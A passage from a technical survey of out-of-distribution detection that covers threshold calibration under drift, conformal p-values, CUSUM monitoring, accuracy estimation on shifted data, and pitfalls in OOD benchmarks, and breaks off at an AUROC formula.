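Developers usually have only clean ID data when they set a detector's threshold. *The Signal in the Noise* points out that these data are enough to set the false-alarm rate, the share of ID inputs that the detector flags by mistake. Balancing false alarms against misses also requires examples of OOD inputs.

### Common threshold rules

Many developers set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out clean inputs. At the 95th percentile, the detector flags about 5% of clean inputs.

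Others set the threshold at the largest clean score, as Mittag and colleagues did on LunarLander. If a new clean input comes from the same source as $n$ held-out ones, each of the $n + 1$ scores is equally likely to be the largest. The false-alarm rate therefore averages $1/(n+1)$, which is 1% with 99 held-out inputs and 0.01% with 9,999. Collecting more clean data makes this detector less sensitive, and a single odd recording can set the threshold.

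A threshold can also be the average clean score plus some number of standard deviations, and Zollicoffer and colleagues used five. This rule needs little data, but its false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the score distribution. At five standard deviations, the rate is one in 3.5 million inputs if the scores follow a bell curve, but it can be as high as one in 26 for other distributions.

The table applies these rules to the 100-component residual model, where clean scores average 100 and OOD scores average 150:

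| Rule | Threshold | False alarms | OOD inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 124 | 5% | 9% |
| 99th percentile | 136 | 1% | 25% |
| Largest of 100 clean scores | about 138 | about 1% | 29% |
| Average plus three standard deviations | 142 | 0.35% | 37% |
| Largest of 10,000 clean scores | about 163 | about 0.01% | 75% |

If squared residuals followed a normal distribution, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would give a false alarm rate of 0.13%. The actual rate is higher because squared residuals have a longer upper tail. Even a low rate can be too high for a fast sensor. At 30 frames per second, a 5% rate produces 90 false alarms a minute.

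### A fixed threshold under harmless noise

Suppose the developer chooses 124, and the light then fades, adding harmless grain to every picture. The noise multiplies the average ID score by $1 + \sigma^2$, so at σ = 0.5 the average is 125, already above the threshold. The last two columns show what happens if the developer raises the threshold to restore a 5% false-alarm rate and OOD pictures carry the same noise:

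| σ | False alarms at 124 | Recalibrated threshold | OOD inputs missed after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 124 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 132 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 155 | 21% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 249 | 50% |

At σ = 0.5 the detector flags half of all familiar pictures, but its AUROC is still 0.95, so a benchmark that reports only AUROC would not show these false alarms.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured a milder version of this failure on 96 combinations of network and dataset, covering photographs, text and scanned documents. Thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate gave a rate of 19.4% on test data. Balachandran attributes the difference to drift, but part of it may arise because some of the networks had trained on the data used to set the thresholds. Correcting for a change in the average did not help, because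 the features had changed mainly in spread.

### When recalibration hides a fault

Recalibration is appropriate if dusk causes the grain, but a failing sensor could cause the same grain. With the threshold at 249, the detector would flag only 5% of the failing sensor's pictures of familiar animals, so the operator would lose the warning that the sensor is failing.

Some detectors keep resetting the threshold as new data arrives. Lee and colleagues set DART's threshold separately for each test batch with Otsu's method, which splits the scores into a low group and a high group so that the scores vary as little as possible within each group. For the scores 1, 2, 2, 8 and 9, it would place the threshold between 2 and 8. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same criterion and suggests applying it to a sliding window of recent inputs, because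 the scale of the scores differs between test environments.

But Otsu's method splits every batch into two groups. If a batch contains only ID inputs and their scores follow a bell curve, the threshold falls in the middle, so the detector flags half of them. DART's tests did not expose this weakness, since half of each batch was OOD.

A detector that stores likely OOD examples from the test data, as OODD does, can also reinforce its own mistakes. If it always adds the highest-scoring inputs from each batch, it will store unusual ID inputs when a batch contains no OOD inputs. Similar ID inputs then score higher, so the detector adds more of them from the next batch.

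Balachandran tested a detector of this kind on streams in which at most 10% of inputs were OOD and arrived in bursts. ID inputs came to make up more than 90% of the store, and AUROC was 0.163 lower on average than for the same detector without updates. In a repeat with new random seeds, it was 0.114 lower. Comparing each candidate with a fixed set of clean inputs before storing it kept the share of wrong entries to about 11% or less, but detection was still no better than with a detector that never updated.

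Balachandran uses two scenarios to prove that no method can always tell harmless drift from OOD inputs without labels. Suppose a detector may flag at most 10% of ID inputs, and 145 of the last 1,000 inputs exceed the old threshold. In one scenario, 50 of the 1,000 inputs are OOD and all 50 exceed the threshold, as do the usual 95 of the 950 ID inputs. In the other, all 1,000 inputs are ID, and harmless drift has raised some of their scores.

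If the OOD scores are distributed like the highest ID scores, the detector can't tell the two streams apart. To stay within the 10% limit in the drift scenario, it can flag only 100 of the 145 inputs. It must do the same when 50 inputs are OOD, so it catches only 69% (100/145) of those 50. An operator therefore needs outside evidence before recalibrating, such as a photograph of a test pattern or a few labelled inputs.

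### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value replaces a raw score with its rank among clean scores. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the usual formula. For $n$ calibration scores $S_1, \ldots, S_n$, from clean inputs that the developer did not use to train the detector,

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S(x)\}}{n + 1} .$$

Suppose the calibration scores are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9. If a new input scores 8, one calibration score is at least as high, so its p-value is (1 + 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.2. A score of 10 gives 0.1, the lowest value possible with nine calibration scores. Flagging at $p \le 0.05$ requires at least 19 calibration scores.

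The detector flags an input when $p \le \alpha$. If the new input is ID and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. The probability of a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$, even if the detection score is so poor that the detector misses most OOD inputs.

This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With 99 calibration scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, about one set in ten gives a false-alarm rate above 7.9%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a stricter cut-off that keeps the rate below a target with a stated confidence. For 90% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, its method would lower the cut-off for 99 scores from 0.05 to 0.02.

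The guarantee no longer holds when in-distribution (ID) data drift. In the residual model, noise with σ = 0.5 gives about half of all ID inputs a p-value of 0.05 or less. A percentile threshold fails in the same way.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe correcting for drift by giving more weight to the calibration inputs that best resemble current data. If 10% of calibration pictures show dusk but half of current ones do, each dusk picture gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each daytime picture gets $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. This works only if the two distributions overlap. With no dusk pictures in the calibration set, there is nothing to reweight, and with only two or three, the p-values become unreliable. The developer must also know that the new inputs are ID, or the weighting will make the detector more likely to accept a fault as normal.

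Balachandran's method, CDC, adjusts the threshold instead. It estimates an upper limit on the share of OOD inputs in recent data and flags fewer inputs to keep the false-alarm rate within its target. If the limit is 5% and the target is 10%, it flags at most 9.5% of the stream. In a stream of 1,000 inputs, that means at most 95 flags and at least 950 ID inputs, so even if every flagged input were ID, the false-alarm rate would be at most 95/950, or 10%.

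CDC kept the false-alarm rate below the 10% target in all 1,695 test conditions where drift had noticeably raised false alarms, averaging 4.2%. But it typically caught only two-thirds as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with labelled test data. Unless the operator supplies a limit instead, its estimate of the OOD share also relies on an assumption that nobody can check without labels.

### Combining several scores

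*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) uses conformal p-values to combine scores with different units. Adding the scores can hide a signal, because an unusually high value of one may cancel an unusually low value of another. Testing each score separately at the 10% level would raise too many false alarms.

Their method sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and flags the input if, for any $i$,

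$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{\alpha i}{K \, C(K)} , \qquad C(K) = (1 + \varepsilon) \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{j} .$$

The sum allows for any dependence between the scores, and $\varepsilon$ allows for an unlucky calibration set. With two scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the limits are 0.017 for the smaller p-value and 0.033 for the larger. P-values of 0.01 and 0.6 trigger an alarm because one score is very unusual. P-values of 0.02 and 0.03 also do, because both scores are fairly unusual.

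Magesh and colleagues combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers, the energy score, and Gram scores, which measure whether activations occur together in unfamiliar ways. With CIFAR-10 as ID and four OOD sets, they compared the share of OOD images detected at a 10% false-alarm rate:

| Detector | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 83–91% | 83–93% |
| Gram | 92–96% | 80–90% |
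| Energy | 73–81% | 42–97% |
| All scores combined | 97–98% | 95–98% |

The main gain from the combination is consistency. On DenseNet, the energy score caught 97% of scene photographs but only 42% of house numbers. The combination was best, or within one percentage point of the best, in seven of the eight comparisons that used house numbers as the in-distribution data.

Magesh and colleagues took their calibration images from the training set, as was done for the thresholds that drifted in Balachandran's experiments. They still measured false-alarm rates within the guaranteed limit, perhaps because their correction is conservative. However, they did not test ID data that drifted, and all the p-values they combine depend on the same calibration set.

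### Accumulating weak evidence

A shift may be too small to detect from one input. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested existing detectors on covariate-shifted versions of ImageNet. Most had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.59 on mild shifts, such as new photographs of the same classes, and 0.74 to 0.76 on larger ones. If the scores for shifted and unshifted inputs follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.76 means that their mean scores differ by one standard deviation. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would flag only 26% of the shifted inputs.

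CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, first standardises each score with the average $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of clean scores, then updates a running total:

$$z_t = \frac{S_t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0} , \qquad C_t = \max(0, \; C_{t-1} + z_t - k) .$$

CUSUM starts its total at zero and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit $h$. The slack $k$ makes the total fall back towards zero while the scores are normal. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift that the operator wants to detect, which gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms.

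With a slack of 0.5 and a limit of 5, a shift of one standard deviation adds $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ per step on average, so the total reaches the limit after about ten steps. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online textbook, works through an example with a slightly larger shift that starts at the eighth observation. The next five standardised values are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43. None of them would trigger a three-standard-deviation rule, but the total rises from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, which triggers an alarm at the fifth value.

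The textbook and JMP, a maker of statistics software, list the average number of steps before an alarm. Both methods here raise alarms for falls as well as rises:

| Shift in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the simpler rule and raises fewer false alarms, although the simpler rule is slightly faster for a large shift. These figures are for independent scores. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so one unusual but harmless scene can raise many scores in a row and make false alarms more frequent.

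CUSUM also depends on an accurate estimate of the clean average, $\mu_0$. If the estimate is wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation, normal data look slightly shifted, and a false alarm comes every 139 steps instead of every 465. If the estimate is half a standard deviation too high, a real shift of one standard deviation looks like 0.5 and takes 38 steps to detect instead of ten. Normal scores also change during a lander's descent, so a single clean average fits them poorly, which may help explain why CUSUM performed at chance level on LunarLander.

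Constant recalibration can prevent CUSUM from detecting slow drift. Suppose dirt on a lens raises the average score by 0.01 standard deviations per step. With a fixed reference, CUSUM typically raises an alarm before step 100. If $\mu_0$ is instead the average of the previous 20 scores, it lags the current average by only about 0.1 standard deviations. The slack of 0.5 exceeds this lag, so the total keeps returning to zero. This continues even after 1,000 steps, when the average score has risen by ten standard deviations. An operator who recalibrates the threshold can avoid this by running CUSUM separately against the original clean reference.

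A conformal martingale accumulates p-values instead of scores. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a version that starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}$ for each new p-value $p$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the factor is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. Eleven consecutive p-values of 0.1 raise the total from 1 to 154, although none of them would trigger an alarm on its own at the 5% level.

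If the data never change and each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, the probability that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. But the total shrinks while the data are normal, so after 100 ordinary steps it would typically take about 53 p-values of 0.1 to reach 100, instead of eleven. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore also provide a version that allows for restarts, which detects late changes faster.

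### Estimating accuracy on a drifted batch

These methods can show that the inputs have changed, but an operator deciding whether to recalibrate also needs to know whether the model still works. Researchers try to find out by estimating the model's accuracy on a whole unlabelled batch. The estimate may show that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70% without identifying which inputs the model got wrong.

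Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a classifier's accuracy on drifted data from its confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of validation images correctly. ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, say 0.6. If only 70% of a batch of foggy images exceeds 0.6, ATC estimates the accuracy on that batch at 70%. This estimate would be too high if the classifier stayed confident while making mistakes.

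Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten algorithms on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the algorithm's scores and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means that the algorithm ranks the models perfectly. The table shows three of the stronger algorithms. Agreement uses how often different models give the same answer, and COTT compares the predicted labels with the mix of true labels in the validation data. The last column counts how many of the ten algorithms exceeded 0.7:

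| Dataset | What changed | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.617 | 0.740 | 0.839 | 2 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 9 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0 |
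| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Patient group | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current algorithms work well on synthetic corruption but generally fail on natural shifts. However, nine algorithms did well with new backgrounds, which are a natural shift, and only two did well on TinyImageNet-C, which uses synthetic corruption. The worst results came from tests on a single subgroup. In one, classifiers had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently mislabelled blond men.

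Stronger corruption usually makes noise easier to detect, but it can also make accuracy harder to estimate. On ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C, an algorithm that checks whether a model's label stays the same after small changes to the image ranked models less accurately as the corruption became more severe.

Estimates can also have a high rank correlation with true accuracy and still be inaccurate. If an algorithm estimates 90%, 80% and 70% for models whose true accuracies are 60%, 50% and 40%, the rank correlation is 1. Such estimates are good enough for choosing the best of several models for a foggy road, but not for deciding whether any of them is safe to use there.

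## Should a detector flag unfamiliar inputs or inputs the model gets wrong?

A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly, so a developer has to decide what an alarm should mean. Under a distribution-based target, the detector should flag inputs from outside the training distribution. Under a failure-based target, it should flag inputs for which the model's output is wrong. An image classifier can meet four situations:

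| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Clean image with the correct label | Clean image that the model misclassifies |
| Unfamiliar input | Noisy image that the model still labels correctly | Image of an unknown class |

A detector with either target should accept the clean image that the model classifies correctly and flag the image from the unknown class. A distribution-based detector should also flag the noisy image, even though the model classifies it correctly, and accept the misclassified clean image. A failure-based detector should accept the noisy image and flag the misclassified clean one.

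In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues describe another option, new-class detection. It counts every shifted image of a known class as in-distribution, even if the model mislabels it.

### Ten images under three targets

Suppose a wildlife classifier receives ten images and a detector gives each one a score:

| Image | Label | Score | Distribution | Failure | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
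| Clean | Right | 0.05 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clean | Right | 0.10 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clean | Right | 0.20 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clean | Wrong | 0.60 | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Clean | Wrong | 0.75 | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Noisy | Right | 0.15 | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Noisy | Right | 0.30 | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Noisy | Wrong | 0.70 | Flag | Flag | Accept |
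| Unknown species | Wrong | 0.25 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Unknown species | Wrong | 0.90 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

With the same scores, the detector's AUROC is 0.96 (24/25) for detecting the model's failures, 0.75 (12/16) for new classes, and 0.68 (17/25) for unfamiliar inputs.

A detector that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs would still do badly at flagging inputs the model gets wrong. If it gave every clean image a score of 0.1 and every other image 0.9, its AUROC would be 1 for unfamiliar inputs but 0.60 for failures, because it gives clean images the same score whether the model gets them right or wrong.

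### The case for judging by failure

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* that users want protection from wrong predictions, whatever the cause. They propose that a detector should accept an input when the model's prediction matches the human label and reject it otherwise. The usual benchmarks instead count every image in the classifier's validation set as in-distribution, so they penalise a detector for rejecting an image that the classifier gets wrong. The proposed rule also applies to shifted images, since rejecting all of them would discard many correct predictions and accepting all of them would let errors through.

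Which detector ranks higher can depend on whether the in-distribution (ID) set includes images the model misclassifies. Zhu and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability (MSP) with GradNorm on four sets of unknown classes, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. MSP's average FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

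Removing mislabelled images may help MSP so much because it allows a stricter threshold. If the classifier mislabels 25 of 100 ID images, a threshold that accepts 95 of the 100 must accept at least 20 of the mislabelled ones. MSP tends to give those images low confidence, so the threshold has to be very lenient, and many images from unknown classes also pass.

Zhu and colleagues compared detectors across 45 classifiers and eight test datasets. In their evaluation, MSP often matched or beat newer detectors, and some detectors nearly failed on one classifier but did best on another.

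For a model that predicts a number, failure is a matter of degree. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, is unrelated to the safety benchmark of the same name by Feng and colleagues. It measures failure as

$$\log_{10} \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{OOD}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{ID}}} ,$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error of the predictions. A value of 0 means that the model is as accurate on OOD materials as on ID ones, and a value of 1 means that its errors are ten times as large. Detectors' AUROC tended to rise with this ratio, so the two targets partly coincide here: detectors found the unfamiliar materials more easily when the model predicted them badly.

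Merging the two kinds of alarm is a problem partly because they call for different responses. A person can label a difficult but familiar photograph, but a fogged lens needs cleaning and an unknown species may require retraining. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes poor separation of misclassified ID images from OOD images as an overlooked limitation of existing detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 differently trained ResNet-50 models, compares OOD images separately with correctly classified and misclassified ID images.

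### The case for judging by distribution

If a detector is scored on whether it flags inputs the model gets wrong, a useful warning can count as a false alarm. For example, a classifier may keep giving correct labels for weeks as dirt builds up on a lens. An operator would want to know about the dirt before the errors begin, but this scoring would penalise every alarm in that period.

A model can also be right by luck. One that guesses between two equally common classes is right about half the time. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which concerns recordings of the brain's electrical activity, argues that nobody should trust a model's predictions on inputs unlike anything in its training data. On that view, a few correct diagnoses from a faulty recording don't justify accepting the recording.

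Some inputs have no correct answer, such as an airplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs, or a photograph of a chair given to an age-estimation network. A tester can still count every output for such inputs as a failure. But an autoencoder or a language model may have no agreed standard of correctness, even on familiar inputs. For these models, we can still ask whether an input resembles the training data.

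The EEG experiments suggest using one score to flag unfamiliar inputs and another to flag inputs the model gets wrong. MSP predicted the classifier's performance on ID recordings well, except at the very highest confidence levels, where it failed. SITN, the generative detector from *The Signal in the Noise*, detected recordings from outside the training distribution well but gave little indication of which ID recordings the classifier would get right. SITN has no access to the classifier, so it cannot reflect the classifier's decision boundaries.

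### The 2025 critique

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepts that a detector should flag inputs from a different distribution, but argues that classifiers are the wrong tool for this. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its training classes. Its uncertainty reflects how unclear the choice is among known labels, and the distance between an input's features and the training features reflects how unusual the input is in terms of what the classifier learned. Neither is in itself evidence of which distribution the input came from.

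For example, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the OOD inputs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the features it computed for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

Even when a model's features differ between OOD and in-distribution inputs, a detector may not pick out the ones that matter. Li and colleagues tested this on four ImageNet classifiers. Keeping only the feature directions that best revealed a particular OOD set raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required OOD images, and directions that helped with one OOD set could make detection worse on another.

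Scores based on the classifier's outputs did badly too. The 14 ImageNet models from the first section had an average FPR95 of 66.5% over three OOD sets, apparently using MSP. Larger models helped only partly. On texture photographs, MSP's FPR95 fell from 71.0% with a ResNet-18 to 48.0% with a very large DINOv2 transformer.

Ensembles and Bayesian networks have a related problem. As ID training data accumulate, the models agree more about how to label an input. With unlimited data their disagreement would disappear, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

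Outlier exposure, which trains a model to be uncertain on OOD examples, improved detection on most sets of new classes, but it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of known classes, including new photographs and synthetic corruptions. If the detector is meant to flag inputs the model gets wrong, this training creates some of the errors the detector must find.

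Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

Li and colleagues also object to generative models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and a model of the ID data estimates only the denominator. They use the two overlapping bell curves from the first section, with ID values centred on 0 and OOD values centred on 2. A perfect model of the ID values gives −2 and 2 the same score, although −2 is far more likely to be ID. Its AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for ranking the values from low to high. A worse model of the ID data, centred far below zero, would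 produce the low-to-high ranking and so score better.

### Replies to the critique

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to the critique and largely agrees with it. In 19 experiments on documents, text and images, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. The model's responses contained the necessary information, but detectors trained only on ID data could not extract it.

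Some representations may not contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs. A linear classifier trained with OOD labels averaged an AUROC of about 0.60 on two of the five materials tasks in *MOOD*, roughly 0.08 above the average detector. On the other three, the classifier was at chance, like the detectors, so a better detector using the same features would probably not help.

A classifier trained on OOD data may learn to recognise a particular dataset instead of unfamiliarity, which is a reason to discount comparisons with it (Lee and Kang, 2026, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*). On ImageNet features, Lee and Kang's linear classifier scored 0.989 on new images from an OOD dataset it had trained on, but 0.917 when that dataset was left out of training. A score that used no OOD data reached 0.891, so about three-quarters of the classifier's lead came from having trained on that dataset.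 This makes the detectors look less deficient, but it also supports Li and colleagues' finding that useful features differ from one OOD set to the next.

The human-centric evaluation, which predates the critique, offers a different defence. Doubt about the label may be good evidence that the prediction is wrong, even if it is weak evidence of the input's origin. In one of Li and colleagues' own tests, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the OOD inputs were sentences drawn from image captions. MSP accepted 95.6% of them. That is a severe failure under a distribution-based target, but the task is the same, so accepting a caption is correct under a failure-based target whenever the model judges it correctly.

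The EEG study also found MSP unsuitable for OOD detection, but it recommends generative detectors, which Li and colleagues reject. The two may disagree because they used different methods and data. Li and colleagues tested likelihoods and the loss of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. These measures failed badly on textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

Li and colleagues agree with one premise of the failure-based view. They say that for mild covariate shifts, such as noisy images or scans from another hospital, many users would rather have a model that handles the inputs well than a detector that flags them.

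### Full-spectrum evaluation

Full-spectrum evaluation builds that preference into a benchmark by counting shifted images of known classes as ID. The ImageNet version by Zhang and colleagues adds the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R and the new photographs of ImageNet-V2 to the ID set. It keeps the standard benchmark's OOD sets, so any difference in the result comes from the added ID images. A detector that flags noisy images therefore scores lower, as in design C.

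The full-spectrum AUROC is an average over the ID images, so it depends on what fraction of them are shifted. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 against 10,000 clean images and 0.60 against 30,000 shifted ones. Its full-spectrum AUROC is $0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.675$. With equal numbers of clean and shifted images, the same detector would score 0.75.

Researchers still disagree about whether the same images count as ID or OOD. In 2026, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* counted ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as ID in its full-spectrum tests, while *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* counted them as OOD. A detector that gives a corrupted image a higher OOD score than a clean one 90% of the time has an AUROC of 0.90 on that pair of datasets if corrupted images count as OOD. If they count as ID,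 the same sensitivity is a drawback, because it makes corrupted images of known animals harder to distinguish from images of unknown ones.

Greater sensitivity to detail can make this worse. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector needs local detail to tell a basket from a bucket, but examining small patches also exposes it to noise. The paper's detector averages over meaningful parts of an object, such as the body and the handle, to reduce noise while keeping useful detail.

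*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ASH-S did best among the methods that alter a classifier's activations in full-spectrum tests on ImageNet and a 200-class subset. The paper's own method performed about as well as the others. ASH-S may not do best on other networks, since it was close to chance on average across the 44 models that Müller and Hein tested.

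Full-spectrum AUROC counts the shifted images as ID whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. If corruption makes the classifier mistake a dog for a teapot, flagging that image lowers the detector's score, whereas Zhu and colleagues would count the flag as a success.

### Known classes in OOD test sets

All these targets depend on correct test labels. In 2023, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein audited the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet and built NINCO as a cleaned alternative. Balachandran reports that in some of the older sets, more than half of the images contained objects from ImageNet classes.

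A detector gets a lower score for correctly accepting ID images that are mislabeled as OOD. Suppose half of an OOD set consists of ordinary ID images. A perfect detector always ranks the true OOD images as more unusual than the ID test images, but it ranks the mislabeled images that way only half the time, so its measured AUROC is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of the mislabeled ones, which make up half the OOD set, so the measured FPR95 is 47.5%.

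Contamination can also make the worse of two detectors score higher. Suppose the hidden ID images have an unusual photographic style. A detector that is insensitive to style might score 0.95 on the real OOD images and 0.50 on the hidden ID images, averaging 0.725. A detector that is sensitive to style might score 0.80 and 0.70, averaging 0.75, and so rank higher because it flags images of known classes.

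The in-distribution data contains errors too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators could not assign to any of the dataset's thousand classes. They concluded that 655 showed something outside those classes and 962 contained a known class, but they could not settle the other 980. One of the 655 is labeled "electric ray" but shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish.

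These 655 images make up only 1.3% of the validation set, but they could affect the threshold. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 50,000 images rejects 2,500, and with a perfect detector, about a quarter of those would be images that really are OOD. Current detectors would reject fewer of the OOD images. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, even the best combination of an ImageNet-trained classifier and a detector accepted 64.4% of them. Wrong labels also distort failure-based tests, because a classifier that calls the barb an electric ray is marked correct.

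### A leaked class

A near-OOD test can also go wrong when its supposedly unknown class was in the training data. In July 2026, Balachandran reported such a case in a benchmark of scanned documents. The test used memos as the OOD class, but memos were in both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector. The detector, which measures how the network's response changes when parts of it are switched off, reached an AUROC of 0.326. It correctly treated memos as familiar, but the test counted this as an error.

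Balachandran then removed the memos, retrained the network and fitted the detectors again:

| Detector | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Response to switched-off parts | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |

The original network also gave a normal result, 0.936, when advertisements, which were absent from its training, replaced memos as the OOD class.

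Balachandran proposes a check for leaked classes that needs no retraining. If a class has leaked into the training data, the network has learned to recognise it, so a linear classifier given the class's labels should separate it almost perfectly. Detectors without the labels should do badly, with a best AUROC below 0.65. High separability alone is weak evidence of a leak, since the linear classifier scored 1.000 on the leaked memos and still scored 0.985 after they were removed from the training data. Together, the two conditions identified 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

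Balachandran also applied the check to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets. It flagged only one pair, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, which Balachandran attributes to the similarity of the two datasets rather than a leak. Leaks are mainly a risk for developers who build their own near-OOD test by relabelling a class the model already knows.

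## What makes a comparison across model families fair?

Even with correct test labels, comparing an autoencoder with a transformer tests more than their detection scores. The models may also differ in accuracy, training recipe, pretraining data and image preprocessing, any of which can change the result. If the transformer's detector performs better, a developer can't tell whether to copy the detector or the training.

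### Raw errors and ranks

Different models produce scores in different units. If a developer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, squared reconstruction error grows by a factor of 255², or 65,025, even though the reconstructions are equally good.

Percentages do not solve the problem. Suppose an autoencoder and a forecasting model receive clean inputs and noisy copies, and the errors in each group follow bell curves whose spread the noise leaves unchanged:

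| | Autoencoder | Forecasting model |
|---|---|---|
| Average clean error | 0.010 | 400 |
| Standard deviation | 0.002 | 200 |
| Average noisy error | 0.016 | 600 |
| Rise in average error | 60% | 50% |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms | 0.0133 | 729 |
| Noisy inputs flagged | 91% | 26% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The autoencoder is a much better detector than the forecasting model because its errors rise by three standard deviations, while the forecasting model's rise by only one. This is true even though the forecasting model's errors rise more in absolute terms and the percentage rises are similar.

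AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, which a change of units doesn't affect. Detection rates are also comparable if each model's threshold is set on its own clean inputs to give the same false-alarm rate.

### How accuracy affects AUROC

A classifier's accuracy can change the AUROC of its detector because the ID test set usually includes images that the classifier gets wrong. If $a$ is the accuracy, and $A_c$ and $A_w$ are the AUROCs against correctly and wrongly classified ID images, then

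$$\text{AUROC} = a A_c + (1 - a) A_w .$$

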